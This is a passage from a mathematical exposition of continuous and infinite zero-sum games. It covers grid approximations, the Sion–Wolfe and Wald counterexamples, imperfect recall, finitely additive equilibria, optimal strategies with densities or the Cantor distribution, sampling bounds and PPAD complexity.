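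In the game of distance, start with the deviations 0 and 1 for both players. The finite game has payoff 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match, so both players mix evenly and the expected payoff is ½. These strategies satisfy the four inequalities for 0 and 1 but violate the one for y = ½, because the minimiser can cut the payoff to ¼ by choosing ½. If we add ½ to the minimiser's deviations, the minimiser plays ½, and the maximiser may play 1 with any probability from ¼ to ¾ and 0 otherwise. Only the even mixture is part of an equilibrium of the whole game. If the maximiser plays 1 with probability 0.3, for example, the minimiser can cut the payoff to 0.21 by choosing 0.3. Some slightly uneven mixtures satisfy the inequalities for any finite set of deviations, but the proof doesn't need a finite set that excludes them all.

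For games that are not zero-sum, each player has a similar set of inequalities with that player's own payoff. Peng and Peng use only a countable dense set of deviations and allow a small error in each inequality. Each condition then involves finitely many coordinates, which matters for their study of the theorem's logical strength. The same proof covers countably many players if each payoff is continuous in the product topology. A finite set of inequalities involves the deviations of only finitely many players, so the others can stay at a fixed default strategy while Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium among those finitely many players.

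### Refining a grid

A more direct way to use finite games is to let the players choose from finer and finer grids. Because u is continuous on a compact set, we can make both grids so fine that moving either player's choice to the nearest grid point changes the payoff by at most ε, whatever the other player does. Let (μ, ν) be an equilibrium of the game on the grid. If the maximiser deviates to a number x with nearest grid point x′, then

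U(δₓ, ν) ≤ U(δₓ′, ν) + ε ≤ U(μ, ν) + ε.

The same holds for the minimiser, so (μ, ν) is an ε-equilibrium of the full game. Because the game is zero-sum, it has a value if such a pair exists for every ε. To get an exact equilibrium, we choose a weakly convergent subsequence of the grid equilibria. Its limit is an equilibrium because U is continuous. The proof for unending games followed the same pattern, with a cut-off after N steps in place of the grid.

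We can calculate every stage for the game of distance. On the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, it is always optimal for the maximiser to mix 0 and 1 evenly. If n is even, ½ is a grid point and the minimiser plays it. Some uneven mixtures are also optimal for the maximiser in this case, but we use the even mixture throughout. If n is odd, the minimiser mixes evenly between the two grid points closest to ½, and the grid game has the value ¼ + 1/(4n²).

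| n | Minimiser's strategy on the grid | Value on the grid | Largest gain from leaving the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 or 2/3 | 5/18 | 1/36 |
| 5 | 2/5 or 3/5 | 13/50 | 1/100 |

The general bound on the gain is 1/n here, since the nearest grid point is at most 1/(2n) away and the payoff changes at most twice as fast as either number. The actual gain is much smaller. For odd n the minimiser never plays ½, but the two points approach ½ as n grows, and the mixtures converge weakly to δ½.

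The grid proof gives an error bound at each stage, but it needs a distance between pure strategies, or some substitute, to measure how fine the grid is. The proof with closed conditions needs no distance, but it gives no error bound at any stage because its finite games are chosen without regard to how well they approximate the original.

Ville proved the zero-sum theorem for continuous payoffs on the unit square in 1938, fourteen years before Glicksberg's paper. Hukukane Nikaido later extended Ville's theorem to compact Hausdorff spaces and studied how to approximate such games with finite sets of strategies. *On equivalent results in minimax theory* (2004) shows that Ville's theorem and several others follow from von Neumann's theorem for finite games. Since the finite theorem has elementary proofs, the zero-sum theorem for continuous payoffs can also be proved without a fixed-point theorem.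 Glicksberg's contribution was to cover non-zero-sum games with any finite number of players.

### Both theorems in a robust Markov game

Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem applies to any suitable compact, convex set, not only to sets of probability measures on a continuum. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) combines it with Tychonoff's product theorem to prove that equilibria exist in certain games with infinitely many states. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, whose joint action determines the rewards and the next-state probabilities. In a robust Markov game, these probabilities may deviate from a nominal model within stated limits, and each agent maximises its own worst-case total reward. The paper's games last a fixed number of steps, each agent has finitely many actions, and policies depend only on the step and the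 current state. The agents' rewards need not sum to zero.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose we know the value V of each next state to each agent. An agent's payoff in state s is then the expected immediate reward plus the worst-case expected value of V. Gai and Shi take the worst case separately for each of the agent's own actions, given the other agents' mixtures. The payoff is therefore linear in the agent's own mixture, so the agent's best responses form a convex set.

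A joint policy for this step assigns a point in a product of simplices to every state. The set of joint policies is therefore a product of compact, convex sets, one for each state, and is compact by Tychonoff's theorem however many states there are. Glicksberg's theorem then gives a fixed point of the best-response map, which is an equilibrium for this step. The payoffs in that equilibrium become the values V for the preceding step.

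In the product topology, a payoff that averages over a continuum of histories can be discontinuous. This problem doesn't arise in this one-step game because the payoff in state s depends only on what the agents do in state s. For the same reason, the infinite-dimensional theorem is convenient here but not necessary. We could instead apply Kakutani's theorem in each state separately and choose one equilibrium per state.

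Neither method ensures that the chosen equilibria vary measurably with the state. This doesn't matter with countably many states, because every function on a countable set is measurable if all subsets of that set are. With a continuum of states, V might be too irregular to have an expected value at the previous step. Gai and Shi cite an earlier proof of the backward recursion for finitely many states, where this problem does not arise. Completing the argument for a continuum would require assuming that rewards and transition probabilities depend measurably on the state, and then showing that the agents can also choose their equilibria measurably.

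## What fails when a hypothesis is dropped?

Glicksberg's theorem assumes that the strategy sets are compact, the payoff is continuous, and the players can mix over complete plans. If we drop any one of these conditions, some zero-sum games have no value and therefore no equilibrium. Weaker conditions often suffice, especially in place of continuity. The theorem also assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many disjoint sets add up. If we relax this rule, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, but these equilibria lack some of the properties that make the concept useful in zero-sum games.

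### Compactness

In a game that Abraham Wald published in 1945, each player names a positive integer, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. A tie pays 0. The opponent can always beat a fixed integer by naming a larger one, and mixing does not help. Since the probabilities in a mixed strategy sum to 1, for every ε > 0 there is an N such that the maximiser's number exceeds N with probability less than ε. If the minimiser names N + 1, the maximiser's expected payoff is below −1 + 2ε. Every strategy of the maximiser therefore guarantees only −1, and by symmetry no strategy of the minimiser guarantees that the maximiser's expected payoff stays below any number less than +1.

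The game has no good approximate equilibrium either. If the expected payoff is v, the maximiser can gain almost 1 − v by deviating, and the minimiser can gain almost v + 1. These gains sum to almost 2, so at least one player can gain almost 1 or more.

The payoff is continuous, because a sequence of integers converges only if it eventually stops changing. But the set of integers is not compact, since the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. We can make the set compact by adding an option ∞ that beats every integer and ties with itself. It is then an equilibrium for both players to name ∞. The payoff is no longer continuous, though, because (n, n + 1) and (n + 1, n) both converge to (∞, ∞) while their payoffs stay at −1 and +1.

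Another way to restore an equilibrium is to make extreme strategies unattractive. Suppose a player who names n must also pay the opponent n/2. Naming 6 or more is then always worse than naming 1, so the game is effectively finite. Mixing evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4 is an equilibrium, since each of these numbers earns 0 on average against that mixture, while 5 earns −1/4 and larger numbers earn even less. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) reviews work that uses such conditions to push best responses back towards a compact set.

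A zero-sum game also has a value when only one player's strategy set is compact, under a mild continuity condition. Wald proved this for bounded payoffs when one player has finitely many strategies and the other has any number. Frenk, Kassay and Protassov extended his result to the case where one player's set is compact in *On Borel Probability Measures and Noncooperative Game Theory* (2002). As in Sion's theorem, only the player with the compact set is certain to have an optimal strategy.

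### Continuity

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game on the unit square that has no value, although both strategy sets are compact. The maximiser picks x and the minimiser picks y, both from 0 to 1, and the payoff is

- −1 if x < y < x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
- +1 otherwise.

We can read this as a battle for two positions. Each commander has one unit of force to divide between the positions. The maximiser sends x to the first position and the minimiser sends y. Each sends the rest to the second position, where the minimiser already has an extra half unit. The larger force at each position takes it. The minimiser wins by taking both positions, and the maximiser wins by taking at least one.

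The maximiser can guarantee 1/3 by playing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The minimiser's best replies are then 1 and any number strictly between 0 and ½. To see that no strategy guarantees more, let a be the probability that x is below ½. If the minimiser plays 1, the maximiser wins only when x is below ½, so the expected payoff is at most a. If the minimiser instead plays y slightly below ½, y beats every x below it and loses to every x above it. As y approaches ½, the probability that x falls between y and ½ tends to zero, so the expected payoff tends to (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a. For any a, at least one of a and 1 − 2a is at most 1/3.

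The minimiser can keep the expected payoff at or below 3/7 by playing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The next table shows why no strategy can guarantee the minimiser a lower bound than this. It gives the payoffs for three replies by the maximiser, where "just below ½" means the limit as x approaches ½ from below. The last row averages these payoffs with weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

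| Maximiser's reply | 0 < y < ½ | y = ½ | ½ < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| just below ½ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 3/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

The average is 5/7 at y = 0 and never below 3/7, so against any mixed strategy of the minimiser, one of the three replies yields at least 3/7 or comes arbitrarily close to it.

The maxmin is therefore 1/3 and the minmax 3/7. Both arguments use a reply just below ½. Each player wants to be closer to ½ than the other, and whoever replies second can do so. The gap is 2/21, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21.

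Refining a grid, which produces an equilibrium when the payoff is continuous, does not work here. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, solved the game on the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. If n is even and at least 4, each player uses only three numbers in equilibrium. With h for the grid point just below ½, the payoffs are:

| | h | ½ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
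| h | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Both players use the probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, in the order of the table, and the value is 2/5 for every even n. As n grows, h approaches ½. In the weak limit, the maximiser plays 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the minimiser plays ½ and 1 with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. These limit strategies are not an equilibrium, because the maximiser can earn 3/5 against the minimiser's limit strategy by playing 0.

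If n is odd, no two grid points differ by exactly ½, so ties at y = x + ½ disappear and the value is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart also adjusted the payoffs near this line to restore the ties. The value becomes 2/5 if the adjustment treats the players equally, 1/3 if it favours the minimiser and 1/2 if it favours the maximiser. Since 1/2 is above the minmax of the original game, the grid values do not bound what the players can achieve in the infinite game.

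### How much continuity a zero-sum game needs

Glicksberg's theorem requires the payoff to be continuous in both strategies jointly. For a zero-sum game with bounded payoffs on compact metric spaces, it is enough that the payoff is continuous in each player's strategy while the other's stays fixed. For example, let both players choose from [0, 1] and let the payoff be

u(x, y) = 2xy/(x² + y²), with u(0, 0) = 0.

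This payoff is continuous in each variable when the other is fixed, but it is not jointly continuous at (0, 0). If both players choose 1/n, the payoff is 1 for every n, but if both choose 0, the payoff is 0.

To prove the general claim, fix a mixed strategy μ of the maximiser and let yₙ converge to y. For every x, u(x, yₙ) converges to u(x, y). Since the payoffs are bounded, their averages over μ also converge, by the dominated convergence theorem. The expected payoff U(μ, δᵧ) is therefore continuous in y. Since U(μ, ν) is the average of this function over the minimiser's mixed strategy ν, U is continuous in ν by the definition of weak convergence. The same argument shows that U is continuous in μ when ν is fixed. U is also linear in each strategy, and both sets of mixed strategies are compact and convex. The hypotheses of Sion's theorem therefore hold, so the game has a value and both players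 have optimal strategies.

Instead of full continuity, Sion's theorem requires only that the payoff be upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's. In other words, if a player's choices converge while the opponent's stays fixed, the limit choice is at least as good for that player as the limit of the payoffs. Wald's game with the option ∞ satisfies this condition, because every integer loses against ∞ but ∞ itself ties, so a player whose choices tend to ∞ does better at the limit. Sion and Wolfe's game violates it, because against y = ½ every x slightly above ½ earns 1 but x = ½ earns 0.

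If only one player's condition holds, that player has an optimal strategy and the other may not. Frenk and colleagues prove that if the minimiser's strategy set is a compact Hausdorff space and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in y for every fixed x, then the game has a value and the minimiser has an optimal strategy. The maximiser's strategy set can be any set, provided the maximiser mixes over only finitely many strategies at a time. The same result holds with the players' roles swapped if the payoff is upper semicontinuous in x for every fixed y.

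A payoff that is upper semicontinuous in both variables jointly gives the maximiser an optimal strategy, and one that is jointly lower semicontinuous gives the minimiser one. If the payoff is only upper semicontinuous, the minimiser may have no optimal strategy. For example, suppose the maximiser has no choice to make and the minimiser picks y from [0, 1]. The payoff is y if y is positive and 1 if y is zero. This payoff is upper semicontinuous and the game has value 0, but no strategy of the minimiser attains it.

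The semicontinuous result is often called Glicksberg's theorem and cited to his 1952 paper, but that paper proves only the continuous case. The correct source is his 1950 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*, which covers games on compact metric spaces.

Sion and Wolfe's game becomes semicontinuous if one player wins all ties. If the minimiser wins them, the payoff is lower semicontinuous and the value is 0. The maximiser then plays 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, and the minimiser plays ½ and 1 with probability ½ each. If the maximiser wins them, the payoff is upper semicontinuous and the value is 1, because x = 1 never loses. Ties occur on only two line segments in the square, but changing who wins them moves the value from 0 to 1.

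### Theorems for discontinuous games

Auctions, price competition and other contests often fail even these weaker conditions, because a player who does slightly better than a rival takes everything. Such games can still have equilibria. Riane (2026), in *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game*, found two equilibria for a rule that Morocco adopted in 2023. Under this rule, the authority estimates a project's cost and sets a reference price halfway between this estimate and the average bid. The highest bid that does not exceed the reference price wins.

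When two bidders both bid below the estimate, the smaller discount wins unless it is less than a third of the larger one. A discount slightly smaller than the rival's always wins, while an equal discount wins only half the time. No pure equilibrium exists, since either bidder can beat any bid they know in advance. Suppose the estimate is 100 and the lowest permitted bid is 73. In one of Riane's equilibria, each bidder draws a bid uniformly from 73 to 91 with probability ½, and uniformly from 91 to 97 otherwise. Against this mixture, any bid from 73 to 97 wins half the time and no bid does better.

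In 1986, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave general conditions under which discontinuous games have mixed-strategy equilibria. The discontinuities must lie on a small set, such as the line where two players choose the same number. The sum of the payoffs must be upper semicontinuous, which it always is in a zero-sum game. A player at a discontinuity must also be able to move slightly to one side, or mix between the two sides, without a sudden loss. Khan and colleagues explain that, under these conditions, every limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids is an equilibrium of the original game.

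The game of two sellers on a street meets these conditions. A seller at the same spot as the rival gets half the customers, and mixing evenly between the spots just to the left and just to the right also gives half on average. Sion and Wolfe's game fails the last condition at x = 1. Against y = 1, x = 1 ties but every slightly smaller x loses, and the maximiser cannot choose a larger x.

Philip Reny's 1999 theorem uses a fixed-point argument instead of grids. Its main condition, better-reply security, applies to every pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium. If v is any limit of the payoffs of pairs that converge to such a pair, some player must have a strategy that earns strictly more than v gives them, even if the opponent's strategy shifts slightly. To use the theorem to prove that a mixed equilibrium exists, one must check the condition for mixed strategies, which can be difficult.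 To prove existence for more than two bidders, Riane instead uses disjoint payoff matching, a later condition on payoffs from pure strategies.

The limit of the grid equilibria shows how Sion and Wolfe's game violates Reny's condition. The payoff at the grid equilibria is 2/5, and the maximiser can earn 3/5 against the minimiser's limit strategy by playing 0. But if the minimiser replaces ½ with a slightly smaller number, playing 0 earns only 1/5. No other strategy secures the maximiser more than 2/5 against all such small changes, and none secures the minimiser a payoff below 2/5.

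Leo Simon and William Zame took a different approach in 1990 by determining the payoffs at discontinuities as part of the solution. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with two sellers on a street of length 1, one restricted to [0, 0.8] and the other to [0.8, 1]. If both stand at 0.8, each gets half the customers. The left-hand seller would rather stand just short of 0.8 and get almost 80 percent, so no equilibrium exists. Simon and Zame would allow any division at 0.8 that averages the limits of nearby payoffs. If the left-hand seller gets 80 percent there, both standing at 0.8 is an equilibrium.

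This restores existence by changing the game. In Sion and Wolfe's game, both ways of awarding ties are allowed, although one gives the value 0 and the other gives the value 1. The method can also lead to a bad strategy. Suppose a player picks a number a from 0 to 1 and receives a, except that picking 0 gives 2. If we replace the 2 with the limit of nearby payoffs, which is 0, the best choice becomes 1, although 0 is best in the original game.

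### Mixing over whole plans

Even a finite game can lack an equilibrium if a player forgets an earlier choice. Suppose that the maximiser picks heads or tails twice but forgets the first pick before making the second. The minimiser secretly picks once. The maximiser scores 1 if their two picks match each other and differ from the minimiser's, and 0 otherwise. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a similar game as a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter must choose the same side twice to get a shot away.

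A policy for the maximiser consists of two probabilities, p for heads on the first pick and r for heads on the second. If the minimiser picks heads with probability q, the expected payoff is

pr(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − r)q.

The policy guarantees the smaller of pr and (1 − p)(1 − r). Their product, p(1 − p)·r(1 − r), is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most ¼. Setting p = r = ½ guarantees ¼. Against a known q, however, the maximiser can pick the minimiser's less likely side both times and earn the larger of q and 1 − q. The minimiser does best with q = ½, which limits the payoff to ½. Since the maximiser can guarantee only ¼ and the minimiser can guarantee only ½, the game has no equilibrium in policies.

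The set of policies is compact and convex, and the payoff is continuous, but the proof fails because the payoff is not linear in the maximiser's own policy. That policy enters the payoff through the products pr and (1 − p)(1 − r). As in the earlier example of showing a coin twice, the best responses do not form a convex set. Against q = ½, always picking heads and always picking tails each earn ½, but tossing a fair coin at each pick earns only ¼. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) attributes the lack of equilibria in its examples to the same cause.

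Mixing over whole plans restores the value ½. The maximiser tosses one coin before the game and plays heads twice or tails twice according to the result. The two picks always agree, and they differ from the minimiser's with probability ½ whatever the minimiser does. But the maximiser must know the result of the toss at both picks, which is a kind of memory. Tewolde and colleagues study policies instead because they want to model players that cannot carry such information, including teams whose members have limited communication. By Kuhn's theorem, the choice between mixing over plans and using policies makes no difference to a player who never forgets.

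A forgetful player can also do better with a policy than with any mixture of plans. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and cannot tell which one he has reached. He gets 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. A plan must prescribe the same action at both exits, so he gets 0 or 1, and no mixture of plans can average more than 1. If he instead drives on with probability x at each exit, his expected payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x), the formula given in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026). At x = 2/3 this is 4/3.

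### Countable additivity

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use finitely additive strategies. The strategy sets can be any sets at all, and the payoffs need not be continuous or measurable. A finitely additive strategy gives every subset of the pure strategies a probability, the whole set has probability 1, and for any two disjoint sets A and B

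p(A ∪ B) = p(A) + p(B).

Under a finitely additive strategy, probabilities add over any finite number of disjoint sets but not necessarily over infinitely many. Such a strategy on the positive integers can therefore give probability 0 to each integer and probability 1 to the set of all integers above n, for every n. We can think of it as choosing an integer larger than any the opponent could name. Similarly, a strategy on [0, 1] can be "just below ½", with probability 1 on every interval (½ − ε, ½) and probability 0 on each single number.

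Such strategies exist because the set of finitely additive strategies is compact. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem, much as it did for ordinary mixed strategies, except that each strategy is now a list of probabilities, one for every subset. The strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on therefore have a cluster point in this set, and any such point gives every finite set probability 0, although the argument does not construct one explicitly.

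The existence proof resembles the one that derives Glicksberg's theorem from finite games. That proof relies on the payoff's continuity to show that the inequality for each deviation defines a closed set. Here, convergence means that the average of every bounded function converges, so each set is closed even without continuity.

Allowing finitely additive strategies helps in some games and has no drawback there. In the game of naming a number below 1, for example, the strategy "just below 1" has an expected payoff of exactly 1, so the maximiser now attains the value. In a game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, every finitely additive equilibrium corresponds to an ordinary one with the same payoffs.

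In Wald's game, suppose that both players use finitely additive strategies that give each integer probability 0. For any integer the maximiser names, the minimiser's is larger with probability 1, so averaging over the minimiser's integer first gives the maximiser an expected payoff of −1. By symmetry, averaging over the maximiser's integer first gives +1. Under countably additive probabilities, Fubini's theorem guarantees that the order does not affect the average of a bounded measurable payoff, but the theorem does not hold for finitely additive ones.

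If each player in Wald's game averages over the opponent's integer first, both calculate that they lose 1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Samuel Karlin overlooked this problem in 1950 when he claimed that finitely additive equilibria exist for every bounded measurable payoff on the unit square. Elena Yanovskaya identified the mistake in 1970.

Khan and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the joint probabilities of pairs of choices part of the equilibrium. These must agree with independent play, so the probability that x lies in A and y in B is the product of the two separate probabilities. This does not determine the probability that x > y, because the set of such pairs is not a finite union of sets of the form A × B. In Wald's game, any expected payoff from −1 to +1 is therefore possible, and each is an equilibrium payoff because a player who switches to an actual integer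 loses for certain. Limits of equilibria of finite games that eventually include every integer give only the payoffs −1, 0 and +1, depending on how the largest integers in the two players' finite sets compare.

Sion and Wolfe's game also has several equilibrium payoffs. If the players can get equally close to ½ from below, the limit of the finite equilibrium payoffs is 2/5. If the minimiser can get closer, the payoff is 1/3. The maximiser then plays 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the minimiser plays "just below ½" and 1 with the same probabilities. If the maximiser can get closer, a similar calculation gives 3/7. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is not fully specified until we say which large finite games it represents. Aspect and Ewerhart, who found the same three values among their grids, conclude more cautiously that finite approximations can be misleading.

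Unlike ordinary zero-sum equilibria, these equilibria can have different payoffs, and a pair of strategies does not determine its expected payoff. Players therefore cannot each work out an optimal strategy alone and rely on the result. The definition also rules out only profitable deviations to actual pure strategies. In the equilibrium with payoff 2/5, a maximiser who was slightly closer to ½ than the minimiser would earn 3/5, but this deviation does not count because every actual number below ½ is further from ½ than the minimiser is.

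In *TANSTAAFE*, Whitmeyer (2026) identified another failure, involving strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some finite mixture of other strategies does better whatever the opponent does. In his zero-sum game, each player picks heads, tails or a positive integer. If both players pick heads or tails, the payoffs are those of matching pennies. Otherwise, the payoff is the maximiser's score minus the minimiser's, where heads and tails score 0 and an integer n scores n/(2(n + 1)), which is always below ½.

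Every integer is strictly dominated by the next one, while heads and tails are not dominated. Deleting all the integers leaves matching pennies, which has value 0. But in the full game, if both players chose only heads or tails, either could earn ¼ by switching to the integer 1, so players cannot ignore the integers. In a finitely additive equilibrium, the set of all integers can have probability 1 although each integer has probability 0, and play then consists entirely of dominated strategies.

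The problem extends beyond finite additivity. Whitmeyer proved that no solution concept can simultaneously exist for every bounded game, disregard the whole set of strictly dominated strategies, and meet a minimal consistency requirement for zero-sum games, namely that the two players never both have a deviation with a positive payoff. However, every game with finitely many players and bounded payoffs has a finitely additive equilibrium that satisfies the weaker condition that each individual dominated strategy has probability 0.

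## What do the equilibria look like, and how hard are they to find?

In a finite game, an optimal strategy is a list of probabilities, while on a continuum it is a probability measure, and Glicksberg's theorem doesn't limit how complicated that measure may be. If the payoff is polynomial, each player always has an optimal strategy that uses only finitely many points. For some other continuous payoffs, the only optimal strategy is a measure that can't be described by a finite list of probabilities or by a density.

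### Finitely many points

A payoff is separable if it is a finite sum of products of continuous functions,

u(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + fₘ(x)gₘ(y).

Every polynomial has this form. Melvin Dresher, Karlin and Shapley introduced zero-sum games with such payoffs around 1950 and showed that each player has an optimal strategy that uses only finitely many points.

The maximiser's mixture affects the payoff only through the averages of f₁, …, fₘ. A pure strategy x gives the point (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)) in m-dimensional space, and a mixture gives a weighted average of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in m-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most m + 1 of them. We can therefore replace any mixture with one that uses at most m + 1 pure strategies and has the same expected payoff against every y, so the replacement is optimal if the original was.

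In the game of distance, the payoff x² − 2xy + y² depends on the maximiser's mixture only through the averages of x and x², so three points are enough, though the maximiser needs only two, 0 and 1. In *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games*, Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2007) extended the result to games that are not zero-sum and tightened the bound by counting only the averages that matter to the other players. In their example, with two payoffs of degree three in each variable, the bound is five points per player under the simple count, and two for the first player and four for the second under the refined one. They also proved that this kind of counting works only for separable games.

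No single bound on the number of pure strategies needed in an optimal mixture covers all polynomial games. Gale and Gross showed in *A Note on Polynomial and Separable Games* that for any two finite mixtures on an interval, some game with a polynomial payoff has them as the two players' only optimal strategies. Their construction contradicted part of a theorem by Dresher, Karlin and Shapley, and a mistake was then found in the theorem's original proof.

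### Densities and the Cantor distribution

If the payoff is not separable, there may be no optimal strategy with finitely many points. Glicksberg and Oliver Gross studied the following payoff on the unit square:

u(x, y) = (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 − xy) / (1 + xy)².

Each player's only optimal strategy is to draw a number with density

p(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x)√x).

This density is positive on the whole interval but favours small numbers, and half of the draws are below 0.172. To check that it is optimal for the maximiser, fix any y and substitute x = t². The expected payoff becomes

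(4(1 + y)/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − t²y)/(1 + t²y)² dt.

The integrand is the derivative of t/(1 + t²y), so the integral is 1/(1 + y) and the payoff is 4/π for every y. Since u(x, y) = u(y, x), the minimiser can use the same density to hold the payoff to 4/π.

To see that no other strategy is optimal, let ν be any optimal strategy of the minimiser. It holds every x to at most 4/π. The maximiser's density earns exactly 4/π against it and covers the whole interval, so every x must earn exactly 4/π. If we divide this equation by 1 + x and compare powers of x, we get

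(2n + 1)(mₙ + mₙ₊₁) = 4/π for n = 0, 1, 2, …,

where mₙ is the average of yⁿ under ν. Since m₀ = 1, these equations fix every mₙ in turn, and the averages of all powers determine a measure on [0, 1]. A separable payoff depends on only finitely many averages, which leaves the players free to choose a simpler mixture.

The value 4/π is irrational, although the payoff has whole-number coefficients. *A Class of Games with Unique Density Function Solutions* (Glicksberg and Gross, 1950) gives another example in which the value is rational and the only solution is still a pair of densities.

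Gross's game in RAND's *A Rational Game on the Square* also has a continuous payoff, a ratio of polynomials with rational coefficients, but each player's only optimal strategy is the Cantor distribution. Each base-three digit of a number drawn from this distribution is 0 or 2, decided by a separate fair coin toss. The first digit is never 1, so no draw falls in the middle third of the interval. The second digit rules out the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The remaining set has total length zero, so the distribution has no density, even though every single number has probability zero.

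*Continuous Games with Given Unique Solutions* (Glicksberg and Gross, 1951) proves that any pair of distributions on the interval is the only solution of some continuous game on the square. *Optimal Sets for Games Over the Square* (Glicksberg and Gross, 1952) proves that any nonempty convex set of distributions that is closed under weak convergence is one player's full set of optimal strategies in some such game.

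The 1952 result has a short proof. We can describe such a set K by countably many conditions ∫ hₙ dμ ≥ 0, where each hₙ is a continuous function with values between −1 and 1. (If K contains only the Cantor distribution, the conditions can fix the averages of x, x², x³ and so on.) Let the payoff be hₙ(x)/n at y = 1/n and 0 at y = 0, with linear interpolation in y. The minimiser can hold the payoff to 0 by choosing y = 0. The maximiser's mixture guarantees 0 exactly when it satisfies every condition, because if it violates the nth, the minimiser can make the expected payoff negative by choosing y = 1/n. The maximiser's optimal strategies are therefore exactly the members of K.

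### Small mixtures nearly suffice

In a finite game, an optimal strategy may have to use every pure strategy. Suppose the maximiser picks one of a million numbers and earns 1 unless the minimiser guesses it, in which case he earns 0. His only optimal strategy is to mix evenly over all million numbers, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.999999. But mixing evenly over only 20 of them guarantees 0.95.

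A sampling argument shows that something similar is true in every game. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let the minimiser have n pure strategies, and let μ be an optimal strategy for the maximiser in a game with value v. Draw k pure strategies independently from μ, and let μ′ be the mixture that plays each draw with probability 1/k. Against any fixed column, the payoff of μ′ is the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose mean is at least v. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average falls more than ε short of v is at most e^(−2kε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the n columns is at most

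n·e^(−2kε²),

which is less than 1 if k > (ln n)/(2ε²). Some sample of that size therefore has no such shortfall, and the corresponding μ′ guarantees at least v − ε.

With a million opposing strategies and ε = 0.05, 2,764 draws are enough, however many strategies the maximiser has. Squaring the number of opposing strategies doubles the bound, while halving ε quadruples it. If both players use mixtures of this kind, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

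We can extend the argument to a continuum of replies with a grid. Suppose the minimiser picks y from [0, 1] and the payoff changes at most L times as fast as y. Divide the interval into N equal parts, with N at least L/ε, and apply the sampling bound to their N midpoints with error ε/2. Every y is within 1/(2N) of a midpoint, so moving to it changes the payoff by at most ε/2, and the total error is at most ε. The number of draws only has to exceed

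2(ln N)/ε².

For L = 10 and ε = 0.05, this gives N = 200 and 4,239 draws. A fine enough grid still exists if the payoff is continuous but has no such L, so an equal-weight mixture of finitely many points comes within ε of the value even in Gross's game.

If y consists of d numbers and the payoff changes by at most L times the largest change in any of them, the grid has Nᵈ points, but the bound on the number of draws grows only in proportion to d. With d = 1,000 and the same L and ε, about 4.2 million draws are enough, although the grid has 200¹⁰⁰⁰ points. The argument proves that a good mixture of this size exists, but the draws come from an optimal strategy, which we would first have to find.

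### From matrix games to PPAD

For a finite two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff matrix. Many methods for finding approximate equilibria repeatedly multiply this matrix by the players' mixed strategies. For about twenty years, the best of these methods needed a number of multiplications roughly proportional to 1/ε to find an ε-approximate equilibrium. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) improves on this rate.

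Finding an equilibrium seems to be much harder if a finite game is not zero-sum. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the problem is to find one, and computer scientists measure its difficulty with a class of search problems called PPAD. The standard problem in this class uses a directed graph with 2ᴺ nodes, each with at most one edge in and one edge out, and a short program that computes the neighbours of any node. Given one node where a path starts, we must find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the path from the first node has to end, but following it may take exponentially many steps. The doors in the proof of Brouwer's theorem connect triangles along paths of this kind.

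A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists. As Stein and colleagues recount, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four or more players. Proofs for three players followed, and then Chen and Deng proved it for two.

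The zero-sum condition makes equilibria easy to find only when there are two players. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the sum of the other two.

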